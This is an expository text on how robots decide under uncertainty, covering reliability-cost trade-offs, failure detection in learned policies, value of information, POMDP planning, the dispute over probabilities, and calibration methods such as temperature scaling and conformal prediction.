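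The test case was a small vision problem in which a program had to find the centre of a bright rectangle in a noisy picture of 32 × 32 pixels. The program could reduce the noise by averaging several pictures of the same scene, so its effort was measured by the number of pictures. One algorithm calculated the centre of gravity of the picture's brightness. According to the formula, with light noise it needed 18 pictures to get within 0.2 pixels of the centre 90 percent of the time, and 73 to get within 0.1. Halving the permitted error therefore takes about four times as many pictures. Increasing reliability took fewer extra pictures than increasing accuracy. With a limit of 0.3 pixels, going from 90 to 95 percent raised the number from 8 to 11.

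The other algorithm slid a template of the rectangle across the picture and chose the best match. With a looser limit of one pixel but noise ten times as strong, it was about as reliable as the first algorithm with the same number of pictures. It also needs more computing per picture, which a count of pictures doesn't include. Which algorithm suits a robot better may depend on whether the robot is short of time to take pictures or short of processor time to analyze them.

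Lima and Saridis checked the first algorithm with 150 simulated runs for each of eight combinations of noise, error limit and required reliability. In seven of the eight, the measured reliability was below the target, in the worst case 83 percent instead of 90. They considered the agreement good on the whole, and suggested that their software's random numbers weren't fully independent. They may be right, but a real camera's errors are likely to be even less independent, for example under constant glare.

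The method has a more serious problem when it judges a whole task. It multiplies the reliabilities of the steps, which again assumes independence. For each step, it uses the reliability of the most reliable algorithm and the cost of the lowest-cost one, which may be two different algorithms. Say a quick grasp works with probability 0.9 at a cost of 1, and a careful grasp works with probability 0.99 at a cost of 5. For a task with five grasps, the method calculates a reliability of 0.99⁵ = 0.95 and a cost of 5. No combination of grasps achieves both, since five quick grasps cost 5 but have a reliability of 0.59, and five careful ones have a reliability of 0.95 but cost 25. The machine might therefore reject a rival plan whose cost is accurately estimated at 10. Keeping each reliability together with its own cost would fix this, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of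 steps.

Lima (1994), in *Intelligent Machines as Hierarchical Stochastic Automata*, his doctoral thesis, replaced the fixed requirement with a single score, which the machine tries to make as low as possible:

*J* = 1 − *R* + *ρC*

*R* is the reliability, *C* is the cost, and *ρ* scales the cost to lie between 0 and 1. Lima said that cost shouldn't overwhelm reliability, and one scaling he suggested was to divide each cost by the highest. The quick grasp then scores 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, and the careful one scores 0.01 + 1 = 1.01. The machine picks the quick grasp because its score is lower. That is fine for picking up a sponge, but cost can still overwhelm reliability with this scaling. The machine would pick the quick grasp even if it worked only one time in five, because its score would be 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.

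The formula also treats every failure as equally bad. Dropping a sponge adds the same amount to *J* as dropping a bottle of acid. A designer could multiply the failure term by a number for the stakes. With a factor of 10, the quick grasp scores 1.2 and the careful one 1.1, so the machine chooses the careful grasp. Under Lima and Saridis's earlier rule, the person who gives the command also sets the required reliability and can raise it when the load is acid.

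Lima also showed how reliability and speed can conflict within a single movement. In one of his examples, a gripper comes down on an object and must reach the right force before a time limit. The controller makes the arm behave like a mass on a damped spring. For a mass of 1 and a stiffness of 100, in consistent units, doubling the damping from 10 to 20 lengthens the first half of the movement from 0.13 seconds to 0.18, but shortens the time the force takes to settle after contact from 0.6 seconds to 0.3. If the limit is 0.4 seconds, only the slower approach will produce a proper grip. Lima noted that this model is reasonable except immediately after contact, when experiments had shown more complicated behaviour. A grip is also most likely to go wrong at that point.

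A machine may not know these reliabilities at the start, so Lima had it learn them from its own successes and failures. He proved that, under certain conditions, the probability that the machine chooses the option with the lowest *J* approaches 1 as the trials continue. He tested this in simulations of a glass furnace and a robot arm, where failures do no damage. Real trials are slower and can break things, and a short run of successes is weak evidence of reliability. A grasp that works 90 percent of the time has about a one-in-three chance of succeeding ten times in a row.

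### Detecting failure in learned robots

PLANEX could determine what to check because programmers had written down the preconditions of every action. Many recent robots have no such list. A vision-language-action model is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. It learns from recorded examples, and nobody specifies the conditions under which it should be able to pick up a cup.

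Before such a robot starts, the best guide to its competence is probably its record on similar tasks, much like Lima's learned reliabilities. But it is hard to decide which tasks count as similar. If a robot has picked up 18 out of 20 mugs, 0.9 is a plausible estimate of its chance with the next mug, but a much less plausible one for a wine glass. This uncertainty makes it more important to detect trouble once the robot is moving.

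*SAFE* (2025) describes a detector that gives a single number, while a robot works, for how likely its task is to fail. Its designers examined the signals inside several vision-language-action models and concluded that these carry general information about whether a task is going well, in a similar form across tasks. They trained the detector on those signals, using both successful and failed attempts. When failure looks likely, the robot can stop, back up or ask for help, which are close to the options PLANEX had.

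The designers tested SAFE on tasks that were not in its training data, and reported that it detected failures better than the other methods they compared, with the best balance between accuracy and speed. Accuracy and speed conflict because an early alarm is based on little evidence, and waiting for more may mean that the alarm comes after the glass has hit the floor. The result is encouraging, but the new tasks in a test may be more like the training tasks than a task in somebody's kitchen would be.

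A different approach needs no examples of failure. *Sentinel*, a monitor that *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes, requires only a set of successful attempts and a description of the task. It makes two checks:

- It compares the short sequences of movements that the robot plans from one moment to the next. A robot can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, but if it keeps switching between the two it may drive straight into it.
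- It gives a video of the robot to a model that can answer questions about pictures, and uses the answers to judge whether the task is progressing.

Each check can catch failures that the other misses. A robot that repeatedly pushes a box against a doorframe is consistent, so only the progress check would catch it. The progress check is also close to the monitor that Shakey's designers wanted when they settled for a counter. However, its answers come from another learned model, which can also make mistakes. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) continues this work with models adapted to particular tasks, and *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) covers how to discover the signs of a coming failure.

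Someone also has to choose the failure score above which the alarm goes off. SAFE uses conformal prediction, a statistical method for setting such limits from past cases. In a simple version, an engineer collects 99 successful attempts, notes the highest failure score in each, and sorts these scores from lowest to highest. If she sets the alarm just above the 90th, at most about 10 percent of future successful attempts should set it off by mistake. This holds only if future attempts come from the same mix of conditions as the 99, and attempts at an unfamiliar task may not. The limit also controls only false alarms, so the detector may still miss most failures.

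Even when a failure detector works equally well on all tasks, an attempt with no alarm is less likely to be a success on unfamiliar ones. Suppose a detector catches 80 percent of failures and gives a false alarm in 10 percent of successful attempts. On familiar tasks, where the robot succeeds 80 percent of the time, an attempt with no alarm is a success with probability 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.04), or about 0.95. On unfamiliar tasks, where the robot succeeds only 30 percent of the time, that probability falls to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14), or about 0.66. An operator who has learned on familiar tasks to trust the absence of an alarm will trust it too much on unfamiliar ones.

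## Deciding whether to act, look again or keep planning

A robot that has low confidence in its plan can carry on, give up, take another look at its surroundings, or keep planning. Looking again and planning longer may each prevent a mistake, but both use time and battery charge. Confidence alone isn't enough to choose between these options, because the robot may be very unsure about something that doesn't affect what it should do next, or nearly sure about something that would be disastrous to get wrong.

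### What a look is worth

Suppose a robot has to fetch a box from one of two rooms and has time to try only one. The box is in the left room with probability 0.7. Picking the correct room earns 100 and picking the wrong one loses 40.

- Go left: 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 40 = 58
- Go right: 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 40 = 2

With no further information, the robot should go left. Now it gets a camera that identifies the correct room 90 percent of the time, whichever room that is. If the camera indicates "left", Bayes' rule raises the probability of the left room to about 0.95. If it indicates "right", the probability of the right room becomes about 0.79. The robot should therefore follow the camera in both cases. It will end up in the correct room 90 percent of the time, for an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 40 = 86.

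The difference between 86 and 58 is the value of information. This is how much the expected utility of the best choice rises if the system first makes an observation, before the cost of observing is subtracted. For possible observations *e* and actions *a*:

VOI = Σ P(*e*) × max EU(*a* | *e*) − max EU(*a*)

The first part is the average value of the best action after each possible observation, weighted by how likely each observation is. The second part is the value of the best action without looking. Here the difference is 28, so the robot should use the camera if that costs less than 28.

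A camera that is correct only 60 percent of the time is worth nothing. If it indicates "right", the probability of the left room falls from 0.7 to 0.61, but left is still the better choice, so the reading changes the robot's confidence but not its action. If the robot followed the reading anyway, its expected utility would drop to 44. In this example, a camera has to be correct more than 70 percent of the time for a single reading to have any value, and a perfect camera is worth 42.

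Several readings can be valuable together even if a single reading isn't. Suppose the 60 percent camera's errors are independent. After two "right" readings, the left room is still slightly more likely, with a probability of 0.51. After three, its probability drops to 0.41, and the robot should switch. A set of three readings is therefore worth 2.8 because it sometimes corrects a mistake, but a robot that evaluates readings one at a time would never take the first.

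The value also depends on what the robot needs to know. *Computational Methods for Task-Directed Sensor Data Fusion and Sensor Planning* describes each sensing task by the type of information it requires, a utility function for how much errors matter, and a cost function for time and other resources. A robot needs only a rough idea of a box's size to drive around it, but may need the position of an edge to within a fraction of an inch to pick it up, so the same camera reading could be very useful for picking up the box and useless for driving around it.

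### Jason and the hungry monkey

Early planning researchers often tested their programs on a puzzle about a monkey and some bananas. The bananas hang out of reach, and the monkey has to push a box under them, climb up and eat. In the original puzzle every action works, so the program only has to find the order of the steps.

Coles gave Jason a task of this kind in 1975, but with uncertainty added. Jason had several infrared proximity sensors and a radio link to a remote computer, which did the navigation and planning. Its builders had mounted an artificial arm on it but not connected it, according to *1971-4*, a short history page about the robot. The program added up the expected costs of the steps in various possible plans to choose between acting at once and first looking with sensors that might be wrong. Coles's abstract claims that Jason could make this comparison, but does not claim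 that it succeeded more often than a robot that always acted at once.

Two years later, Feldman and Sproull (1977), in *Decision Theory and Artificial Intelligence II*, worked through a version of the puzzle with all the numbers. Being fed is worth 200 to their monkey, and giving up is worth 0. Walking costs 1 per unit of distance, pushing a box costs 10 per unit, climbing costs 20 and eating costs 5. The room has four boxes. Each is wooden with probability 0.8 and otherwise cardboard, which collapses under the monkey. For the best-placed box, walking costs 13 and pushing costs 36:

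- Wooden: 200 − 13 − 36 − 20 − 5 = 126
- Cardboard: −13 − 36 − 20 = −69
- Expected utility: 0.8 × 126 − 0.2 × 69 = 87

The monkey can also test a box before pushing it. Looking from a distance subtracts 20 from the plan's value and gives the right answer 90 percent of the time. Walking up to the box and thumping it subtracts 10 and is always right. If a test indicates cardboard, the monkey gives up.

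| Strategy | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Push the box and climb without testing it | 87 |
| Walk to the box and thump it first | 88 |
| Look from a distance first | 69 |
| Look from a distance, then thump | 63 |

In one case out of five, the thump saves the monkey a useless push and climb that would have reduced the plan's value by 56. The information is therefore worth 0.2 × 56 = 11.2, slightly more than the 10 that thumping subtracts. The distant look subtracts 20 and provides information worth only about 2. Thumping is better by so little that Feldman and Sproull suggested a planner might treat the two best strategies as equal, since the numbers are rough.

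A second box makes a failure less serious. If the monkey clears away the mess after a collapse and tries another box, the value of the plan without tests rises from 87 to 96. The best combination of tests and fallback plans reaches 105.

Feldman and Sproull also turned the calculation into a simple rule for a room with one box. If the monkey is less than 50 units from the box, it should thump the box only when the bananas are at least 3 units from the box. At 3 units, a useless push and climb reduces utility by 50, and one-fifth of that is 10, the same reduction as a thump. A robot could follow this stored rule without calculating utilities. The rule would work as long as the utility reductions and probabilities behind it stayed the same.

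Feldman and Sproull worked through the monkey example on paper and did not report running it on a robot. But their framework grew out of programs that worked on real data. In 1974, Feldman and Yakimovsky used decision theory in a program that divided pictures into regions, and Feldman and Sproull called it quite successful.

### Where to look, and when

The monkey knows where the boxes are, but a real robot may have to find them first. Feldman and Sproull divided the floor into squares and gave each one a probability of containing a box. They also estimated how much the robot would gain by using a box from that square. To decide which square to examine first, the robot calculates a score for each:

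score = utility of a box found there − cost of looking / probability of finding one

Suppose each look reduces the robot's utility by 4. A box in the near square would be worth 60, and the probability of finding one there is 0.1, so the near square's score is 60 − 4/0.1 = 20. A box in the far square would be worth 50, with a probability of 0.4, so its score is 50 − 4/0.4 = 40. The robot should therefore look in the far square first. If it looks in the second square only when the first is empty, this order has an expected utility of 17.2, compared with 16.4 for the reverse order.

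The probabilities can reflect ordinary knowledge, such as that boxes are more common in a garage than in a house. A program of this kind by Garvey and Tenenbaum looked for objects in pictures of offices. It used where objects were likely to be, such as telephones on tables, and the estimated effort of distinguishing colours or surfaces.

Deciding when to look is harder. Suppose a robot has to stack two blocks. If it locates both before moving anything, it will find out early if one is missing and won't waste effort on a stack it can't finish. But the second block may be easier to see once the robot has moved the first out of the way. The arm might also drop a block onto objects the robot has already located, which would make the earlier measurements useless. Feldman and Sproull proposed that a planner should try the look at different points in the plan and keep the version with the highest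 expected utility. A robot that needs a toothpick should probably look for one early, because toothpicks are rare and the plan depends on finding one.

### When to stop planning

The last third of Munson's 1971 paper describes a cost-effectiveness scheme in which planning and acting compete for the robot's resources. A perfectly rational robot would keep planning only while that was a better use of them than acting. One difficulty is that the robot has to estimate how much its plan would improve if it kept planning, and the most direct way to find out is to do the planning.

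In his doctoral thesis, *Strategy Construction using a Synthesis of Heuristic and Decision-Theoretic Methods*, Sproull (1977) wrote that Munson had thought utility would be a powerful aid in developing strategies, but that nobody had put the ideas into practice. Sproull's own interest came from a block-stacking system at Stanford. Different students had written its programs for finding edges, recognising blocks and moving the arm. Somebody had to decide how long the edge finder should work on a picture before the arm moved. Improving each program separately couldn't settle this, because the answer depended on how good the edges had to be for the next program.

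The monkey paper gives a simple stopping rule. For each plan, the planner calculates the expected utility and an upper bound on the expected utility of any improved version. The monkey's plan with a fallback has an expected utility of 96 and an upper bound of 104, so further planning can add at most 8. If another round of planning would itself reduce utility by more than 8, the monkey should act.

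This rule identifies when more planning can't be worthwhile, but not when it probably will be. If another round subtracts 1 unit of value and has a one-in-a-hundred chance of adding 8, its average benefit is only 0.08, but the rule still allows it. Feldman and Sproull called the rule crude and said it would be better to use the expected benefit of planning, if a program could calculate it.

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed that idea in work they published around 1990. They treated a computation as an action whose value comes from its effect on what the machine does next. In outline:

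value of computation = expected gain from a changed choice − cost of the time it takes

Suppose a robot rates one route at 60 and another at 50, and could study the second more closely, using time worth 3 units. If the study is equally likely to change the second rating to 70 or to 30, the robot has a one-in-two chance of finding a route that is better by 10. The expected gain is 5, so the study has a net value of 2 and the robot should do it. If the new rating would be either 55 or 45, the study can't change the choice and the robot should set off at once. If the chance of a 70 is only one in ten, the expected gain is 1, which is less than the value of the time, so the robot should skip the study. Feldman and Sproull's rule would still allow it, because the largest possible gain is 10.

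This is the value of information again, applied to a computation instead of a camera, except that deciding whether to think also takes time. A robot that analysed that decision properly would need to decide how long to analyse it, and so on without end. Russell and Wefald avoided this by making quick estimates based on experience of similar computations, usually considering one step at a time. Considering single steps can make the robot stop too early, as with the weak camera. If it takes three steps of planning to change the robot's choice, each step looks worthless on its own.

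Sproull's program, PEGASUS, dealt with the effort of planning in a task without cameras or motors. It planned trips, such as one from Stanford to the University of Rochester, for a traveller who had described their preferences. It began with crude plans and an upper bound on each plan's value to the traveller, then added details that tended to expose problems and lower the bound. Suppose flying has a bound of 80 and taking the train has a bound of 60. If a long wait between flights lowers the bound for flying to 55, the program can switch to working on the train plan.

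Sproull used the term "P-optimal" for a plan that is best after accounting for the time and other resources used to find it. By this standard, a robot with a slow computer may be right to settle for a plan that a robot with a fast one should reject. He admitted that PEGASUS was only a beginning, because it took these resources into account when deciding when to stop planning, but not when choosing between planning methods.

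### Planning with a belief as the starting point

The camera example stops after a fixed number of looks, while a robot can usually decide after each look whether it needs another. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a way to describe this kind of problem. "Partially observable" means that the robot's sensors don't fully reveal the state of the world. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. The description has five main parts:

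- the possible states, such as the box being in the left room or the right room
- the possible actions, including looking
- the probability of each new state after each action
- the probability of each observation in each state
- the reward or cost of each action in each state

The robot plans from its belief, a list giving the probability of each state. An action and an observation lead to a new belief by Bayes' rule. The value of a belief *b* is:

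V(*b*) = max [R(*b*, *a*) + γ Σ P(*o* | *b*, *a*) × V(*b′*)]

R(*b*, *a*) is the expected immediate reward for action *a*, *o* is an observation, *b′* is the belief that follows, and γ is the discount factor for later rewards. The maximum is over the actions. There is no need to add a bonus for gathering information, because a look that reduces the immediate reward may still lead to a belief with a higher value.

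Suppose the robot in the two-room example can use the 90 percent camera as often as it likes, at a cost of 5 each time, and the errors are independent. With no discounting, the best policy works like this:

1. Take one look. If it indicates "left", the probability of the left room is 0.95, and the robot goes left. Another look would cost more than it is worth.
2. If it indicates "right", the probability of the right room is only 0.79, so the robot looks again.
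3. If the second look also indicates "right", that probability rises to 0.97 and the robot goes right.
4. If the second look indicates "left", the two readings cancel out. The robot is back at its original belief and starts again.

This policy has an expected utility of about 87 after subtracting the penalty for looking. Taking exactly one look is worth 81, and going straight to the left room is worth 58. Although the payoffs are the same, the robot needs more evidence to go right than to go left because it started out believing that the box was on the left.

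Exact solutions quickly take too long to compute as problems grow. With one box and two rooms, a single number describes the robot's belief. With ten boxes, there are 1,024 possible arrangements, and with twenty, more than a million. The number of possible futures also grows. With three actions and two possible observations after each one, planning ten steps ahead involves about 60 million sequences. In 1987, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that finding the best policy for a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete. Computer scientists believe that no method can solve every problem in that class in a reasonable time.

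Sproull had already met this problem in a simpler form. He cited Peter Hart's result that a search guaranteed to find the best plan in a tree of uncertain outcomes must examine nearly the whole tree. PEGASUS therefore first searched plans whose outcomes were certain, then used probabilities only for the most promising ones.

Later programs mostly used approximate solutions. Some calculate values only for beliefs the robot is likely to reach, and others simulate a sample of possible futures from its present belief. These methods made much larger problems practical, but a bad approximation can remove the reason for using a POMDP. A well-known approximation, QMDP, assumes that all uncertainty will disappear after the next action. Suppose the robot could also wait, with a penalty of 1. QMDP values waiting at 100 − 1 = 99, because it assumes that the box's location will then be certain. So the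 robot waits, gains no information, and repeats the same calculation, and it could keep waiting indefinitely.

### The dispute over probabilities

All these methods need numbers, and in an influential 1969 paper, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes argued that a machine usually can't get them. They wanted machines to reason in formal logic and accepted that such a system would eventually need to express probabilities, but they objected to attaching a number to every statement. They argued that the information needed to assign the numbers is not ordinarily available, so a system that required them would be "epistemologically inadequate", meaning unable to express what a person in its position knows.

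They also thought it was unclear how to assign probabilities to general statements. If each of a building's hundred doors opens inwards with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the statement "every door in this building opens inwards" has a probability of only 0.37. But someone who knows that one builder fitted every door the same way may be almost certain of it. The right probability depends on how the direction of one door is related to the directions of the others, which a list of separate probabilities leaves out.

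Feldman and Sproull took the shortage of numbers seriously. A planner that uses Bayes' rule with a series of tests may need a huge number of conditional probabilities, because test failures can be related, as when dim light makes two visual tests fail together. They called this a painful problem and an important subject for research. Their main reply was that a designer who leaves the numbers out and ranks one plan above another is still implicitly assessing probabilities and utilities.

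Peter Cheeseman, who also worked on estimating robots' positions, strengthened the case for probability in 1985 with *In Defense of Probability*. He argued that a probability measures how strongly the available evidence supports a belief, so a machine can use one without a long record of identical cases. If the machine has little evidence, a new observation should change the probability a lot.

Judea Pearl's 1988 book on probabilistic reasoning showed how a program can reduce the number of probabilities it needs by using a network to record which facts directly influence which others. Suppose a robot reasons about twenty facts, each either true or false. A full table of their combinations needs more than a million probabilities. If each fact depends directly on at most three others, a network needs at most 20 × 8 = 160. The network can also include a fact such as "the room is dim" and connect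 it to both visual tests, so that the program doesn't treat their shared mistakes as independent evidence. This works only if the designer, or a learning program, has found the right connections.

Such networks later gained parts for actions and utilities. Dean and Wellman's *Planning and Control* combined techniques from artificial intelligence, control theory and operations research for robotics and other complex systems. Calculations of this kind are now ordinary course material. Niekum teaches them at the University of Massachusetts in *Decision Networks and Value of Perfect Information*, using the example of whether to take an umbrella after seeing a weather forecast.

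A robot often doesn't need accurate numbers to choose well. Suppose the designer in the two-room example doesn't know the loss, *L*, from choosing the wrong room. The 90 percent camera is worth 20 + 0.2*L*, which is between 24 and 40 for any loss between 20 and 100, so a look that costs 5 is worth taking anywhere in that range. The designer can vary the starting probability too. With the original loss of 40, the camera is worth 42 if the left room has a probability of 0.6, and 14 if it has a probability of 0.8. Feldman and Sproull recommended this kind of check, which decision theorists call sensitivity analysis, to find out which numbers are worth improving.

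The objection is much stronger for rare disasters. Suppose a successful delivery adds 100 points of value and an accident subtracts 1,000,000. An accident rate of one in 10,000 then lowers the expected value of each trip by 100, which cancels the benefit of the delivery. A rate of one in a million lowers it by only 1. To be 95 percent confident from trials alone that the rate is below one in 10,000, the designer would need about 30,000 trips without an accident, all under conditions like those the robot will face. Learning from data has supplied many of the numbers that McCarthy and Hayes thought were missing, such as sensor error rates, but it can't easily supply the rate of rare accidents.

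### Unlike goods on one scale

Using a single utility scale means comparing things that may seem to have nothing in common, such as minutes of delay and a small chance of injury. Better data won't settle how many minutes of delay are as bad as that chance of injury.

Supporters of utility point out that people make such choices all the time. Flying may be faster and safer than driving, but more expensive. Feldman and Sproull argued that a utility function makes the tradeoff explicit, including how far the price would have to change before driving became better. Symbolic rules are also harder to extend, and Sproull's example was adding trains to a travel planner. With utilities, the designer enters the trains' speed, cost and reliability, and the existing calculation compares them with the other ways to travel. If the planner uses symbolic rules, someone may have to write new rules to compare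 trains with planes and with cars.

Feldman and Sproull also suggested recording each plan's time, energy and money as separate totals and combining them only when comparing plans. A designer can then inspect the totals and combine them in more complicated ways than a simple sum. In the basic monkey example, adding up costs can't express an aversion to risk, such as preferring a guaranteed 50 to an even chance of 0 or 110, so they proposed applying a further function to the total.

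Avoiding a value scale can hide the same trade-off inside a number that seems to measure evidence. Sproull noticed that MYCIN's certainty factors mixed empirical probability with other things, including doctors' caution when missing a diagnosis would be serious. The program had no separate way to represent how much the consequences mattered to the patient or what a laboratory test would cost. A reader couldn't tell from a high factor whether the disease was likely or just dangerous to miss.

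That is a strong argument for keeping confidence and value separate, but it doesn't show that every value fits on one scale. Suppose a hospital can't choose between a robot that delivers medicine two minutes faster and one that makes less noise at night. If the two were exactly equal in value, making the fast robot one second faster should make it the better choice, yet the hospital might still be unable to choose. Its managers may have no fixed rate for trading speed against noise, and a precise rate in the program would then represent a preference that nobody has.

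The best reply is probably to use a range of exchange rates instead of a single one. If one plan is best across the whole range, the robot can act on it. If the best plan changes within the range, more computing won't settle which plan to choose, and the robot may need to ask a person. This only partly answers the objection, because someone still has to choose the range and decide which goods to count.

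### Measuring the value of looking in current robots

Many current robots choose their movements with a trained neural network and never calculate the value of an observation. In *The Value of Sensory Information to a Robot*, Krishna, Hu and Jayaraman (2025) measured that value by withholding observations at various moments during a task and recording how much worse the robot performed. They tested robots of several designs, including some trained by imitation, some trained by reinforcement learning and some that plan with a model of the world.

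The method could show, for example, that a robot can safely ignore its camera while its arm crosses empty space but needs it as the fingers close around a cup. An engineer could use this to save computing or to choose where to put a better sensor. Unlike Feldman and Sproull's calculation, the method doesn't require anyone to estimate the probability of each error beforehand. However, it only measures how much the information helps that particular robot, and a better robot might benefit more. If a robot has learned to ignore a warning light, for instance, hiding the light won't change its performance.

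The measurement also relies on the task's own score, so an observation that only prevents harm the score leaves out has no measured value.

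## Whether stated confidence matches the facts

The calculated value of a look depends on the probabilities the robot uses. In the two-room example, a single reading was valuable from a camera that was 90 percent accurate and worthless from one that was 60 percent accurate. An engineer has to check the robot's figure for its camera by comparing the readings with where the box turned out to be, because more planning won't reveal that the figure is wrong.

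Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency: claims made at 80% confidence prove right 80% of the time. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration like this:

P(correct | confidence = *p*) = *p*, for every *p* from 0 to 1

Nobody can confirm exactly whether stated confidence matches the facts from a limited number of answers, so researchers group answers with similar confidence and count how many in each group are right.

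### Calibration, accuracy and telling right from wrong

Suppose a system answers 200 questions. It attaches 90% confidence to 100 of its answers, of which 70 are right, and 60% confidence to the other 100, of which 60 are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − confidence|

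Here it is 0.5 × |0.70 − 0.90| + 0.5 × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.10.

A second system gives the same 200 answers but attaches 65% confidence to every one. Since 130 of the 200 are right, its calibration error is zero. But its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to trust.

Accuracy, the share of answers that are right, is 0.65 for both systems. The AUROC is a common measure of a separate ability, telling right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

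The Brier score measures both calibration and this ability. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lower score is better. The table adds a third system, which gives the same answers but replaces 90% with 70%.

| Confidence attached to the two groups | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
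| 90% and 60% | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.55 |
| 65% for every answer | 0.65 | 0 | 0.228 | 0.50 |
| 70% and 60% | 0.65 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.55 |

Always stating 65% gets a better Brier score than the original system, because overconfidence worsened the original score more than distinguishing between the groups improved it. Correcting the 90% to 70% removes the overconfidence while still distinguishing between the groups.

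Overconfidence matters most when someone acts on it. If acting on a right answer earns 1 point and acting on a wrong one loses 4, acting is worthwhile only above 80% confidence. A planner using the first system would act on the 100 answers marked 90%, for an expected gain of 50 points. Because only 70 of those answers are right, it would actually lose 50.

The calibration error also depends on how the answers are grouped. Suppose that 80 of the answers marked 60% had been right instead of 60. The system would then be 20 points too cautious in that group and 20 points too confident in the other, for an error of 0.20. With all 200 answers in a single group, average confidence and accuracy would both be 75%, and the error would be zero.

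### What the early designers checked

Glenn Brier published his score for checking stated confidence in 1950, in a journal for weather forecasters, well before work on Shakey began. Some robot designers did test their numbers. Lima and Saridis in effect checked calibration when they compared a target reliability with the share of simulated runs that succeeded. Smith and Cheeseman compared the position errors that their formulas predicted with simulated ones. In Albus's design, confidence in part of the world model falls when its predictions are wrong, and Moravec proposed that robots learn their sensors' error rates from finished maps.

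So the early figures were checked to some extent, but the first two tests compared formulas with simulations that shared many of the formulas' assumptions. The other two schemes adjust confidence without counting how often claims at a given confidence level prove right. Such a count couldn't test MYCIN's certainty factors, because a factor of 0.5 didn't predict any particular frequency.

A calibration test requires only a list of confidences and outcomes. How the program produced its confidences doesn't matter, so the test is well suited to neural networks, where nobody wrote down the rules.

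### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues applied such tests to networks that classify pictures and documents. On a set of small colour photographs in 100 categories, an old five-layer design had a calibration error of 0.05, while a 110-layer network was more accurate but had an error of 0.17. They suggested that the larger error arises because, once a network classifies almost all of its training examples correctly, training can still improve its score by raising its confidence. The network's accuracy on new pictures may benefit, but its probabilities get worse.

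Their remedy, temperature scaling, changes the confidence after training and leaves the network alone. The network gives each possible answer a raw score *z*, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every score by the same number, *T*:

confidence = largest value of exp(*z*ₖ / *T*) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

A *T* above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together. The engineer chooses the *T* that gives the correct answers the highest probability on a separate set of examples. The order of the answers stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. For the 110-layer network, adjusting *T* cut the calibration error from 0.165 to 0.013.

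A single value of *T* can't correct both groups in the example. If each of the 200 questions has two possible answers, the best *T* is about 2.4, which turns 90% into 71% and 60% into 54%. The calibration error falls from 0.10 to about 0.035, but the confidence for the second group, which was accurate before, is now too low. More flexible corrections can do better or much worse. On photographs of 200 bird species, a correction with tens of thousands of adjustable numbers raised the error from 0.09 to 0.21, because it fitted the quirks of a small set of examples.

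Guo's finding that better networks are worse calibrated hasn't held up as a general rule. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) looked at newer designs, and later researchers cite it for finding that more accurate networks are generally better calibrated.

### Ensembles

An ensemble is a group of models that estimate the same thing. In the standard version, an engineer trains several networks from different random starting points and averages their probabilities. Suppose five networks classify an object as a cup or a bowl. If three give "cup" a probability of 0.95 and two give it 0.05, the average is 0.59. Each network's probability is close to 0 or 1, but because the networks disagree, the average is closer to 0.5. Averaging helps less when all five networks learned from the same pictures and make the same mistake.

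Training and running five large robot models takes a lot of computation, so Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, used a single model at a time and reworded its instruction 20 times, for example from "pick up" to "lift". They averaged the model's confidence across the 20 wordings and used them only for that, while the robot carried out the original instruction. This lowered the calibration error of one model, OpenVLA, from 0.088 to 0.053 on a set of tasks, but the error of another, MolmoAct, rose very slightly.

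*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) also uses an ensemble, and checks whether tasks with higher uncertainty have lower success rates. The paper calls this calibration, but its main measure, a rank correlation, depends only on how the tasks are ordered. A secondary measure checks how closely the relationship follows a straight line. Neither compares a stated probability with a success rate, so a robot that gives a 99% chance of success to tasks it completes half the time and 98% to tasks it never completes would get a perfect result on both.

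### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, the method that SAFE uses to set its alarm limit, can also replace a single answer with a set of answers that should contain the correct one at a chosen rate. In its simplest form, it works like this:

1. The engineer chooses a score that is high when an answer fits the model's output badly. A common choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to that answer.
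2. She collects *n* new examples with known answers and calculates the score of the correct answer in each.
3. She sorts these scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the limit. α is the error rate she will accept.
4. For each new case, the program outputs every answer whose score is at or below the limit.

With 99 examples and α = 0.1, the limit is the 90th-lowest score. If that score is 0.65, the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.35. If the model gives "cup" 0.55, "bowl" 0.40 and "jar" 0.05, the program outputs "cup or bowl". If it gives "cup" 0.90, the program outputs "cup" alone. Some robots ask a person when the set contains more than one option, as in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026).

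The set is guaranteed to contain the correct answer with probability at least 1 − α if the old and new examples are exchangeable, which means that every order of them is equally likely. The new case's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places among the old ones, so it has at least a 90 percent chance of being in the lowest 90. This argument doesn't depend on the model's quality, though a bad model produces large sets. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the technique as making no assumptions about the model and minimal ones about the data.

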